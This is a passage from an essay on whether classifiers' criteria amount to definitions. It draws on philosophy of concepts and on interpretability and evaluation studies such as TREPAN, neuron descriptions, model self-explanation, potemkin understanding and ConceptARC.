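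The even-number definition explains evenness in terms of doubling, which people already understand. In one sense the weights also use familiar terms, since anyone who can multiply and add can follow them. But someone who had never come across a chair would not learn what one is by working through the whole printout, which only describes arithmetic on the brightness of pixels.

The weights are not short. Those of ResNet-50 would fill 50,000 pages at 500 to a page.

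Someone can trace how a photograph's score for "chair" came to exceed its scores for the other labels. This explains the network's verdict, but not why the object is a chair. Socrates' objection applies here almost unchanged, because the people who labelled the training photographs called the objects chairs because they were chairs, and the network learned from those labels. The parallel is imperfect, since people did decide whether to call beanbags chairs, and perhaps their decision helped to make beanbags chairs. Even if it did, the network's verdicts had no part in it.

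The weights can help to correct some labelling mistakes. If a tired labeller marks a photograph of a lamp as a chair, a network trained on thousands of other labels may classify it differently, prompting somebody to check. But when the network's output conflicts with a careful person's judgement about an object in plain view, the builders normally conclude that the network is wrong. By contrast, nobody concludes that the definition of an even number is wrong because a pupil disagrees with it.

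### Ten features out of twenty

Whether a definition is short depends partly on the vocabulary. Suppose something counts as a chair if it has at least 10 of 20 given features. That rule takes one line. Now suppose that the only way to write a rule is as a list of alternatives, each naming features that are enough by themselves, such as "a seat and a back and four legs". Every set of 10 features out of the 20 is then a separate alternative, and the number of such sets is

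20! ÷ (10! × 10!) = 184,756

At 50 lines to a page, the list's 184,756 lines fill nearly 3,700 pages. No line can be dropped, because an object with exactly the 10 features on one line satisfies no other line. Valiant notes that a rule of this kind, in which an extra feature never counts against an object, has only one list of alternatives without redundancy, so no shorter list exists. Minsky's five-of-six rule needs only 6 lines in the same form. Valiant also remarks that lists of alternatives seem "particularly easy for humans to comprehend", which is true of Minsky's list but not of one this long.

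The choice of vocabulary affects learning as well as length. In Valiant's procedure for learning such a list, the learner takes an example of the concept and leaves out its features one at a time, asking the teacher each time whether the remaining features are still enough. When no more features can go, the learner has found one alternative. If the learner may fail 5% of the time and miss 5% of positive cases, Valiant's guarantee for the 20-feature rule allows for about 7.4 million examples and 3.7 million questions. A learner who already knows that the rule has the form "at least so many of these 20" has only 20 rules to choose from, and by the textbook bound 120 labelled examples are enough. These figures are upper limits, but the difference comes entirely from the learner having the idea of counting.

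A researcher with the right vocabulary might therefore be able to reduce a network's weights to a page. The researcher could also shorten them trivially, by inventing the word "glair" for whatever the network labels "chair" and defining chairs as glairs, but that definition would be useless because nobody can understand "glair" without the network. "At least 10 of these 20" is a real improvement on the list because people already knew how to count.

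Even the one-line version, that a chair is anything with at least 10 of the 20 listed features, would not have satisfied Socrates. It would pick out the chairs, and someone could use it to overrule a hasty verdict, but it doesn't explain why those features matter or why 10 are enough. Someone who knows that a chair has to support a sitting body can explain why legs and a seat are on the list and the colour of the varnish isn't.

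### Analysis without a definition

Perhaps analysing a concept doesn't require a definition. Chalmers and Jackson argue for this in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), using one of Gettier's cases. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The belief Smith inferred is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

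Anyone who has the concept of knowledge can reach this verdict just by thinking about the description. They can't be deducing it from an agreed definition of knowledge, since there isn't one. Chalmers and Jackson point out that people usually use verdicts on cases to judge definitions, rather than the reverse. When someone proposes a definition, others look for a case it gets wrong, and if they find one, the definition has to be rejected.

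People might instead be relying on a narrower rule, for example that a belief inferred solely from a false belief isn't knowledge. Chalmers and Jackson reply that there seems to be no end to such rules, because otherwise philosophers could combine them into a definition. And people would give up any of these rules if they met a clear counterexample.

On this account, someone who has a concept can judge statements of the form "if the world is like this, then the concept applies to these things". The description of the world must contain enough information and must not use the concept itself or a near-synonym. Philosophers analyse a concept by judging many such cases and noticing which features affect their judgements. They may arrive at longer and longer expressions that fit the cases better and better, but they are not guaranteed to reach a finite one without counterexamples. Jackson is more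 hopeful than Chalmers that finite definitions exist, especially if philosophers are allowed to clear up confusions in the ordinary concept.

Like a person on this account, the classifier gives verdicts on cases without having a definition. But Chalmers and Jackson require verdicts on fully described scenarios, and a photograph is a very incomplete description. It doesn't show whether the chair is full-sized, or whether it is painted cardboard. No photograph could show why Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford.

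They discuss a similar gap in the case of water. Someone who has the concept of water can tell by reflection that a glass of H₂O is a glass of water, but only if the description includes a good deal about where H₂O is found and how it looks and behaves. Likewise, "if a picture has these pixels, it shows a chair" depends on facts about cameras, furniture and what people photograph. A person can add such facts to the description and think again. An ordinary classifier has no input for them, so nobody can tell it to suppose, for example, that the object in the picture weighs ten grams.

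Another difference is that people can defend their verdict about Smith by reasoning from the description, while the evidence that a classifier's verdicts are right comes from testing it on photographs that people have labelled. Someone could use the classifier to predict what people would say about similar photographs, and could look for regularities in its answers. This would give them material for an analysis, but they would still have to do the analysis themselves.

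Language models come closer to what Chalmers and Jackson describe, because a user can give one a scenario, add a fact and see whether the verdict changes. The case of Smith and the Ford is in many textbooks, so a correct verdict on it is weak evidence that the model can judge such cases. A newly invented case that depends on the same point would be a better test.

### Whether there is a tidy definition to find

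In "Prototypes and Conceptual Analysis" (1992), William Ramsey offered a less hopeful explanation of the failed definitions. He argued that philosophers who looked for tidy definitions were assuming that people sort things by necessary and sufficient conditions. If people instead compare each case with a prototype, no such conditions lie behind their verdicts, and searching for them may be hopeless. Laurence and Margolis report in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (1999) that Stephen Stich came to a similar view.

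*Concepts Don't Work That Way*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects psychological evidence for Ramsey's account. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. They are also more inclined to expect other birds to catch a disease if they hear that robins have caught it than if they hear that eagles have. The post concludes that the brain does not store concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions.

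But people can treat some examples as better than others even when they know a definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 4 as a better example of an even number than 106, although they knew that 106 is just as even. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that children recognise circles for years before they learn that a circle is the set of points at the same distance from a centre. That definition is correct regardless of how the children recognised circles. The commenter added that even a rule that works 99% of the time could persuade someone that a whale isn't a fish.

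Circles and even numbers are convenient examples because they have exact mathematical definitions, but furniture is harder to define. The verdicts that Hampton reanalysed mostly fit a rule that counts something as a member if it is similar enough to a prototype. Someone could write that rule down, like the rule about 10 features out of 20, but not as a short list of conditions that every member meets. Ramsey's argument is therefore a good reason to stop expecting such a list for "furniture", but a weaker reason to think that no rule of any kind exists.

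It is even less of a problem for Chalmers and Jackson, who never promised a finite definition but do need people's verdicts to be dependable. The students in *Natural categories* reversed under 3% of their verdicts on clear cases, so this requirement seems reasonable if it excludes borderline cases such as bookends. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and conceptual analysis*, criticise Jackson on other grounds. For instance, they deny that conceptual analysis helps to explain how people categorise things or understand one another, though they think intuitions about cases may still have a significant role.

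If Ramsey is right that chairs have no tidy definition, we can't fault a network for failing to produce one. But the network's weights still aren't a definition, because they are too long and don't explain why anything is a chair.

### Patterns in moral verdicts

Socrates observes in the *Euthyphro* that people settle disagreements about numbers by calculating and disagreements about weight by weighing. They have no similar method for disagreements about what is just or good, which is why those make them angry. A definition would be most useful there, but moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy doubt that anyone will find one. They hold that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, pleasure usually makes an activity better, but a bully's pleasure makes the bullying worse.

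Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this is possible only if right acts follow some pattern that the learner picks up, since otherwise the old cases would be no guide to new ones. Chalmers and Jackson cite the paper as giving reasons for optimism about finite analyses. A particularist can accept that there is a pattern and still deny that anyone can state it. On that view, people with moral experience recognise the pattern when they meet it, but can describe it only in words such as "cruel" and "fair", which raise the same difficulty.

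The short rule "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" handles the case of the bully, so that case doesn't show that the pattern can't be put into words. To show that, particularists need the exceptions to have exceptions of their own, without end. The argument from learning gives some reason to think that the exceptions do end, because a learner's brain is finite and has to hold whatever it learned. But something finite can still be impractically long, like the list of 184,756 alternatives. So the argument supports the claim that there is a pattern much better than the claim that somebody could write it down.

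It also starts from the premise that people who learned from different cases broadly agree about new ones. This is true of chairs but less true of right and wrong. For example, Euthyphro's own relatives thought it impious of him to prosecute his father.

Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how someone could learn to judge moral cases without principles. Marcello Guarini explored this idea in "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases" (2006). He trained a small network on brief descriptions of killing and letting die, with details such as the motive and the result, and labelled each case acceptable or unacceptable. He gave the network no principles, such as "killing in self-defence is acceptable", but it learned to classify the training cases and had some success with new ones.

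The network sorted cases without using any stated principle, as Dancy thought possible. But its verdicts on new cases came from a fixed set of weights, so they followed a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. The experiment can't show whether anyone could state the pattern in people's moral verdicts, because Guarini built his cases from a small set of ingredients and had already decided which details to include. With so few ingredients, someone could in principle write out the network's verdict on every combination, whereas particularists think that almost any detail of a real situation might matter.

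Guarini concluded that some sorting of cases may be possible without principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases. Suppose someone thinks one killing acceptable and another unacceptable, but finds no difference between them that seems to matter. One verdict has to change, and to decide which, they have to ask what sort of difference would matter in general. A network that classifies one case at a time never makes this comparison. Geach's two inquirers would have to make it whenever their criterion conflicted with an agreed example. They could argue about whether to give up the criterion or the example only if both could read the criterion.

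## Attempts to get a description out of a classifier

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have been trying to turn classifiers' criteria into descriptions people can read. Some build a second, simpler model that imitates the classifier. Others show people what the classifier responds to and ask them to name it. If the classifier is a language model, researchers can also ask it to describe its criteria. Whichever method they use, they still have to check that the description is true of the classifier.

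### Fidelity

The usual measure of a description is fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the classifier. Fidelity differs from accuracy, the share of cases on which a verdict is right. If a classifier labels garden tables "chair", a faithful description has to count them as chairs too.

High fidelity can be misleading because most cases are easy. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 900 might show ordinary dining chairs and floor lamps, and 100 might show harder cases, such as stools with very low backs. A description that agrees with the classifier on all the easy photographs and half of the hard ones has a fidelity of 95%, but on the hard ones it does no better than a coin toss. Someone would want to consult the description for the hard photographs, since anyone can guess what the classifier will do with a dining chair.

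One remedy is to measure fidelity separately on the cases that matter. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a method for turning a network into a list of rules, does this for the test cases that the network gets wrong, because people often want an explanation to understand a model's errors. A description that captured only what chairs are like, and nothing about the classifier, would score well overall but badly on those cases.

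### A tree grown from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). It builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. TREPAN treats the network's decision function as the target concept, so the tree is meant to match the network even where the network is wrong.

The program works as follows:

1. It has the network label all the training examples, and uses these labels instead of the original ones.
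2. It looks for the question about a single feature that best separates the cases the network labels differently. If too few examples reach this point in the tree, it makes up more and has the network label them, so that it always considers at least 1,000.
3. It tries to improve the question by adding conditions, so that "Does it have a back?" might become "Does it have at least two of these three features?"
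4. On each new branch it has the network label further made-up cases, and it ends the branch if nearly all of them get the same label.
5. It picks the unfinished branch where another question could do most to raise fidelity, and goes back to step 2. It stops when no branches are left or the tree has reached a maximum size.

An ordinary program for growing decision trees has fewer examples to work with each time a branch divides, so it often chooses the last questions badly. TREPAN avoids this because it can always generate more cases and use the network to label them. However, it draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. The generated cases can therefore combine features that never occur together, so the tree partly describes how the network classifies unnatural inputs.

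The third step can make a tree much shorter. Minsky's chair rule, which requires at least five of six parts, is a single question of this kind. A tree whose questions each covered only one part would need 20 of them to express the rule.

In the fifth step, TREPAN scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A branch that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so the program expands it first. A branch that only 1% of cases reach scores 0.005 even with 50% disagreement, which is no better than chance. If the tree has a maximum size, the program may reach it before expanding the branches for such rare, hard cases.

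Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks for four tasks and allowed each tree up to 15 questions. The figures are averages over several networks and trees.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Finding protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
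| Classifying members of Congress by their votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees were shorter than those a standard program grew directly from the original labels, and more accurate on all four tasks, though for promoters the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. For protein-coding regions, the standard program's trees averaged 155 questions and were right 90.3% of the time. So questioning a network can be a good way to get a short, accurate tree, whether or not the tree describes the network well.

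The tree doesn't describe the network's mistakes well for promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. There are only two labels, so the network and the tree agree only when both are right or both are wrong. Given the figures in the table, both must be right on about 82% of cases and both wrong on just under 4%. The network is wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduces only about 40% of its mistakes, compared with about 83% for the Congress task. Someone using the promoter tree to find out why the network made a mistake would usually find that the tree gave the correct label.

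A larger tree could match the network more closely, but fewer people could follow it. Craven and Shavlik point out that some networks may need very large trees to match them closely, so their program lets the user limit the tree's size. They measured a tree's readability by counting its questions and the conditions in those questions, but did not test whether people understood the trees.

TREPAN also relied on its questions being about things people already had words for, such as a politician's votes or a patient's test results. The inputs from a photograph are pixels, and a question such as "Is the red value of pixel 40,312 above 97?" means nothing to anybody. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes later versions of TREPAN, including one that removes unimportant inputs before growing the tree and one that allows fuzzy conditions, but neither change would provide words for patterns of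 pixels.

### Naming what changed in a face

People can describe what a network responds to themselves if researchers can show it to them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried this with a network that predicted whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail defendants before trial. The network received only the pixels of each defendant's mug shot, yet it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

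Judges' decisions vary partly in ways that no algorithm can predict from the available information, so the photographs account for up to half of the predictable variation, not half of all the variation. If everything on record about the cases accounted for 20% of the variation, for example, the photographs alone would account for up to 10%.

*Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the mug shots remained highly predictive after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour, other demographic facts and the facial features that earlier research had emphasised. The network had therefore picked up something other than these factors.

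To find out what it was, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic faces. They altered a face step by step to raise or lower the first network's prediction. The face generator kept the results looking like faces, much as Mordvintsev and colleagues had to make their images of bananas resemble natural photographs. Participants then compared faces with high and low predicted risk and described how they differed. According to Bocconi University's report of a talk on the study, over 30% of the participants identified "well groomed" as the difference. A second feature was "heavy-faced". Both features were related to judges' decisions, beyond what known demographic and psychological factors could explain.

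People wrote the description by looking at pictures from the network, whose prediction determined which way each face changed. The description is therefore better evidence about the network than the retina researchers' measurements of real eyes. But a face can change in many ways at once, and people tend to name the change that is easiest to notice. To test the name "grooming", researchers could alter only the grooming in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

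The procedure can't name anything that people don't notice or can't put into words, and two phrases seem unlikely to cover everything a network detects in a face. One could measure how much remains unnamed by having people rate many mug shots for grooming and heaviness and checking how closely their ratings reproduce the network's predictions.

Judges also sort cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that people, including experts, did not know about these features, even tacitly. If the judges were responding to grooming, they were like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right without realising that position mattered. But grooming might go along with something else the judges noticed in court, such as how a defendant behaved. "Well groomed" could then be a good description of the defendants judges release without being the reason judges release them.

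### Descriptions of single units

If a whole network is too complicated to describe, a researcher might describe one unit at a time. A network has far too many units for people to do this by hand, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues had one language model describe the units of another. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 300,000 units in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. It then used each description to predict the unit's activity on ten passages of text. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

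Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best descriptions, all for units in the 0.6% that scored at least 0.8. The units were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text examples that activated the units. One unit described as "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not to one about Thursday.

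The descriptions had scored well because of the same problem as with fidelity. A unit might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Five of the ten passages in the scoring test are those the unit responds to most strongly, which all contain "2000", and the other five are random. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

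Huang and colleagues also tested whether the units played the role that their descriptions suggested. They swapped activity between inputs, as in the test with dining rooms. If certain units in GPT-2 XL represent the year, copying their activity from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They did this for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places. On most tasks, swapping units chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as swapping units chosen at random. The descriptions did better than chance only for numbers.

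The relevant units did exist. When Huang and colleagues instead chose units whose activity closely followed the words in question, swapping them had a much larger effect. But they had to swap hundreds of units, and they found no task in which changing a single one was enough. So part of the problem is describing units separately, which fits earlier findings about chairs and curtains in vision networks.

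The descriptions were also worded imprecisely. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the unit should respond to a question mark. Over 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better because its statements have exact meanings. But an exact statement about a vague pattern would be either wrong in places or very long.

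If researchers name the directions that sparse autoencoders find by looking only at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly, the names could be wrong in the same way as "the years 2000 and 2001".

### Asking the classifier itself

A language model can both sort cases and describe rules, so a researcher can ask it what rule it is using. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with simple rules about strings of five words, such as that the string contains "lizard" or that its second word is "fire". The model was given labelled examples and had to label a new string in one test and state the rule in another.

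A model can label ordinary strings correctly while following a slightly different rule from the intended one. The researchers therefore also used altered strings, such as one with "parisian" in place of "paris" or "recieve" in place of "receive". They accepted any stated rule that fitted the model's labels over a wide range of strings, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind.

For each model, the researchers picked the three kinds of rule on which it sorted best. Each description came from the model that had done the sorting.

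| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling ordinary strings | 99% | 100% |
| Labelling altered strings | 90% | 93% |
| Choosing the rule from two options | 45% | 100% |
| Stating the rule | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 labelled strings nearly as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two options. Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further, until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rules, it failed every time. Training it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule helped very little when they tested it on the tenth. It still never stated the rule for seven of the ten kinds, and its accuracy exceeded 15% for only one.

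The rules probably don't explain these failures, since they were as easy to state as "It contains the word 'lizard'". The failures show that a system can sort almost perfectly by a one-sentence rule and still be unable to state it. However, GPT-3, unlike GPT-4, had no general training in following instructions. Sherburn and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference between the two models but not all of it, because GPT-3 did so badly even after training on the task.

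GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret. The labelled examples were in its prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out from them. Its statement could then match its verdicts without describing how it had reached them. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that a correct statement is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its failure on more than a quarter of these rules is weak evidence about present models.

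In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a meaningless six-letter name. A training example might show that one function returns 6 when given 19, but no example stated a function's definition. The researchers then asked the model what each function computed, without showing it any inputs and outputs in the prompt and without letting it reason in writing first.

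The model could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down" for the function that turns 19 into 6, even when the function added an unusual number such as 883. It could also often find the input that would produce a given output. But it did poorly on functions that both multiply and add, and it was only slightly better than the researchers' baseline at predicting the result of applying one function after another.

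In another experiment, the training data gave the distances between known cities and an unknown one called "City 50337". When asked to name the city, models trained this way gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average.

The model had no list of examples from which to read the definition. It could in principle have recalled its training examples and worked out the rule when asked. But a model without this training did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in its prompt, so the trained models had probably worked out the function during training. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Valiant's robots and elephants, except that this learner could also state what it had learned.

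But the model could already describe these functions. Its earlier training had included "add 14" many times, so the new training may only have had to attach a new name to a rule it had already learned. It did worse as the rules became more complicated. Chairs are hard to describe because there seems to be no short description of them, and this experiment gives no reason to think that a model would find one.

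In the GPT-3 experiments, the model had to pick up a new rule from each prompt, whereas in the arithmetic experiments, GPT-3.5 learned one fixed function for each name over thousands of examples. This, along with the difference between the models, may explain why GPT-3.5 could state what it had learned and GPT-3 couldn't.

### Correct definitions and wrong verdicts

A model can also give a good definition and not follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

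"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models", like Valiant's work, treats a way of understanding a concept as a function from cases to verdicts. The paper's argument is that an exam can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. In the terms of learning theory, the set of candidate functions is small. If language models can misunderstand concepts in many more ways, the same few questions won't rule out every misunderstanding. A "potemkin" is a case where a model passes the exam but has the wrong function.

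Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The models failed at producing and editing examples 40% of the time.

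When deciding whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The reported failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate on these yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1.

The same models gave the verdicts and wrote the definitions. Their definitions captured the public concepts well but did not accurately describe how the models sorted cases. A likely explanation is that many textbooks define terms such as "sunk cost fallacy", so a model can learn to write a definition without having to apply it. GPT-3 had the opposite problem, since it followed rules about words but failed to state them.

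The argument that this isn't human understanding depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, which seems too strong. Plenty of students can define Pareto optimality and then misjudge an example, and many people who know what a sonnet is can't write one. Some of the cases may also have been borderline, such as those on psychological biases, for which experts judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. But neither point explains the poem that didn't rhyme, since GPT-4o correctly identified its own answer as wrong.

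### Right answers and unintended rules

Abstract puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because a model has to find the rule and can't repeat it from a textbook. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of 480 easier puzzles of this kind, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

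In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three language models from 2025 solve these puzzles and state the rules they used. They compared the results with earlier data from people. The models received the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour, while people saw pictures. OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people.

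The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into those that matched the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way and those that didn't fit the examples at all. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted every example but produced the wrong grid for the new case. In another, the task was to pick out the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second-smallest number among the least common ones, which happened to give the right answer.

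When the models could also run programs, about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, the figure was about 7%. A score based only on correct grids would therefore overstate how often the models found the intended idea.

These figures may overstate the gap between people and o3. Around 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended, the human figure would have been about a quarter, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points. The format may also account for some of the gap, because the colour codes were a real pattern in what the models received, and nobody has tested whether people who saw only numbers would use them too. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers had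 taken high scores in this format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference.

The stated rules came from the models themselves, so they might not be the rules the models used. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where both were wrong. This is a kind of fidelity, but each puzzle tested it on only one new grid. The match is also weaker evidence than it would be for a pure classifier, because the model produced the rule and the grid in the same answer and could have made one fit the other.

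When the models received pictures instead of numbers, o3's share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models sometimes recognised the rule but failed to apply it, often because they got the size of the grid wrong. Counting only correct grids would therefore understate what the models had grasped from the pictures.

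More recent work has focused on testing the same rule in several ways. *PotARCin* (2026) adapts the idea of potemkins to these puzzles. It tests each rule along five dimensions, and in one of them the model has to write the rule as a program. A program gives an exact answer for every grid, so researchers can check whether a model that has written a correct program also follows it on the other tests. But a model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time, even if its mistakes are random slips. The benchmark therefore compares failures across the five dimensions with failures on the same number of questions within one dimension.

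Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each puzzle. They tested open-weight models, but not the strongest commercial ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. Its accuracy varied a lot between concepts, with 83% for finding the centre of something but only 33% for counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

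Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding test. A model with a 63.5% chance on each grid, independent of the others, would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. A model that scored near 24% must therefore have done much better on some puzzles than on others, as one would expect if it had found a dependable rule for only some of them. The scores measure answers on grids, not stated rules, so they don't directly show whether the model found the intended rules. But an unintended rule is more likely to fail on at least one of ten varied grids than on a single grid.

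Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. The puzzles formed clear groups there, mainly according to what happened to the objects, such as whether they moved, disappeared or changed colour. Concepts such as "inside and outside" affected the grouping less. A puzzle about removing things from inside a box could therefore be closer to one about removing things from the top of a grid than to one about recolouring things inside a box. The models may still have a concept of inside, since some of them solved most of the puzzles that required it. But a description that used only the designers' 16 concepts would miss the main way the models group the puzzles.
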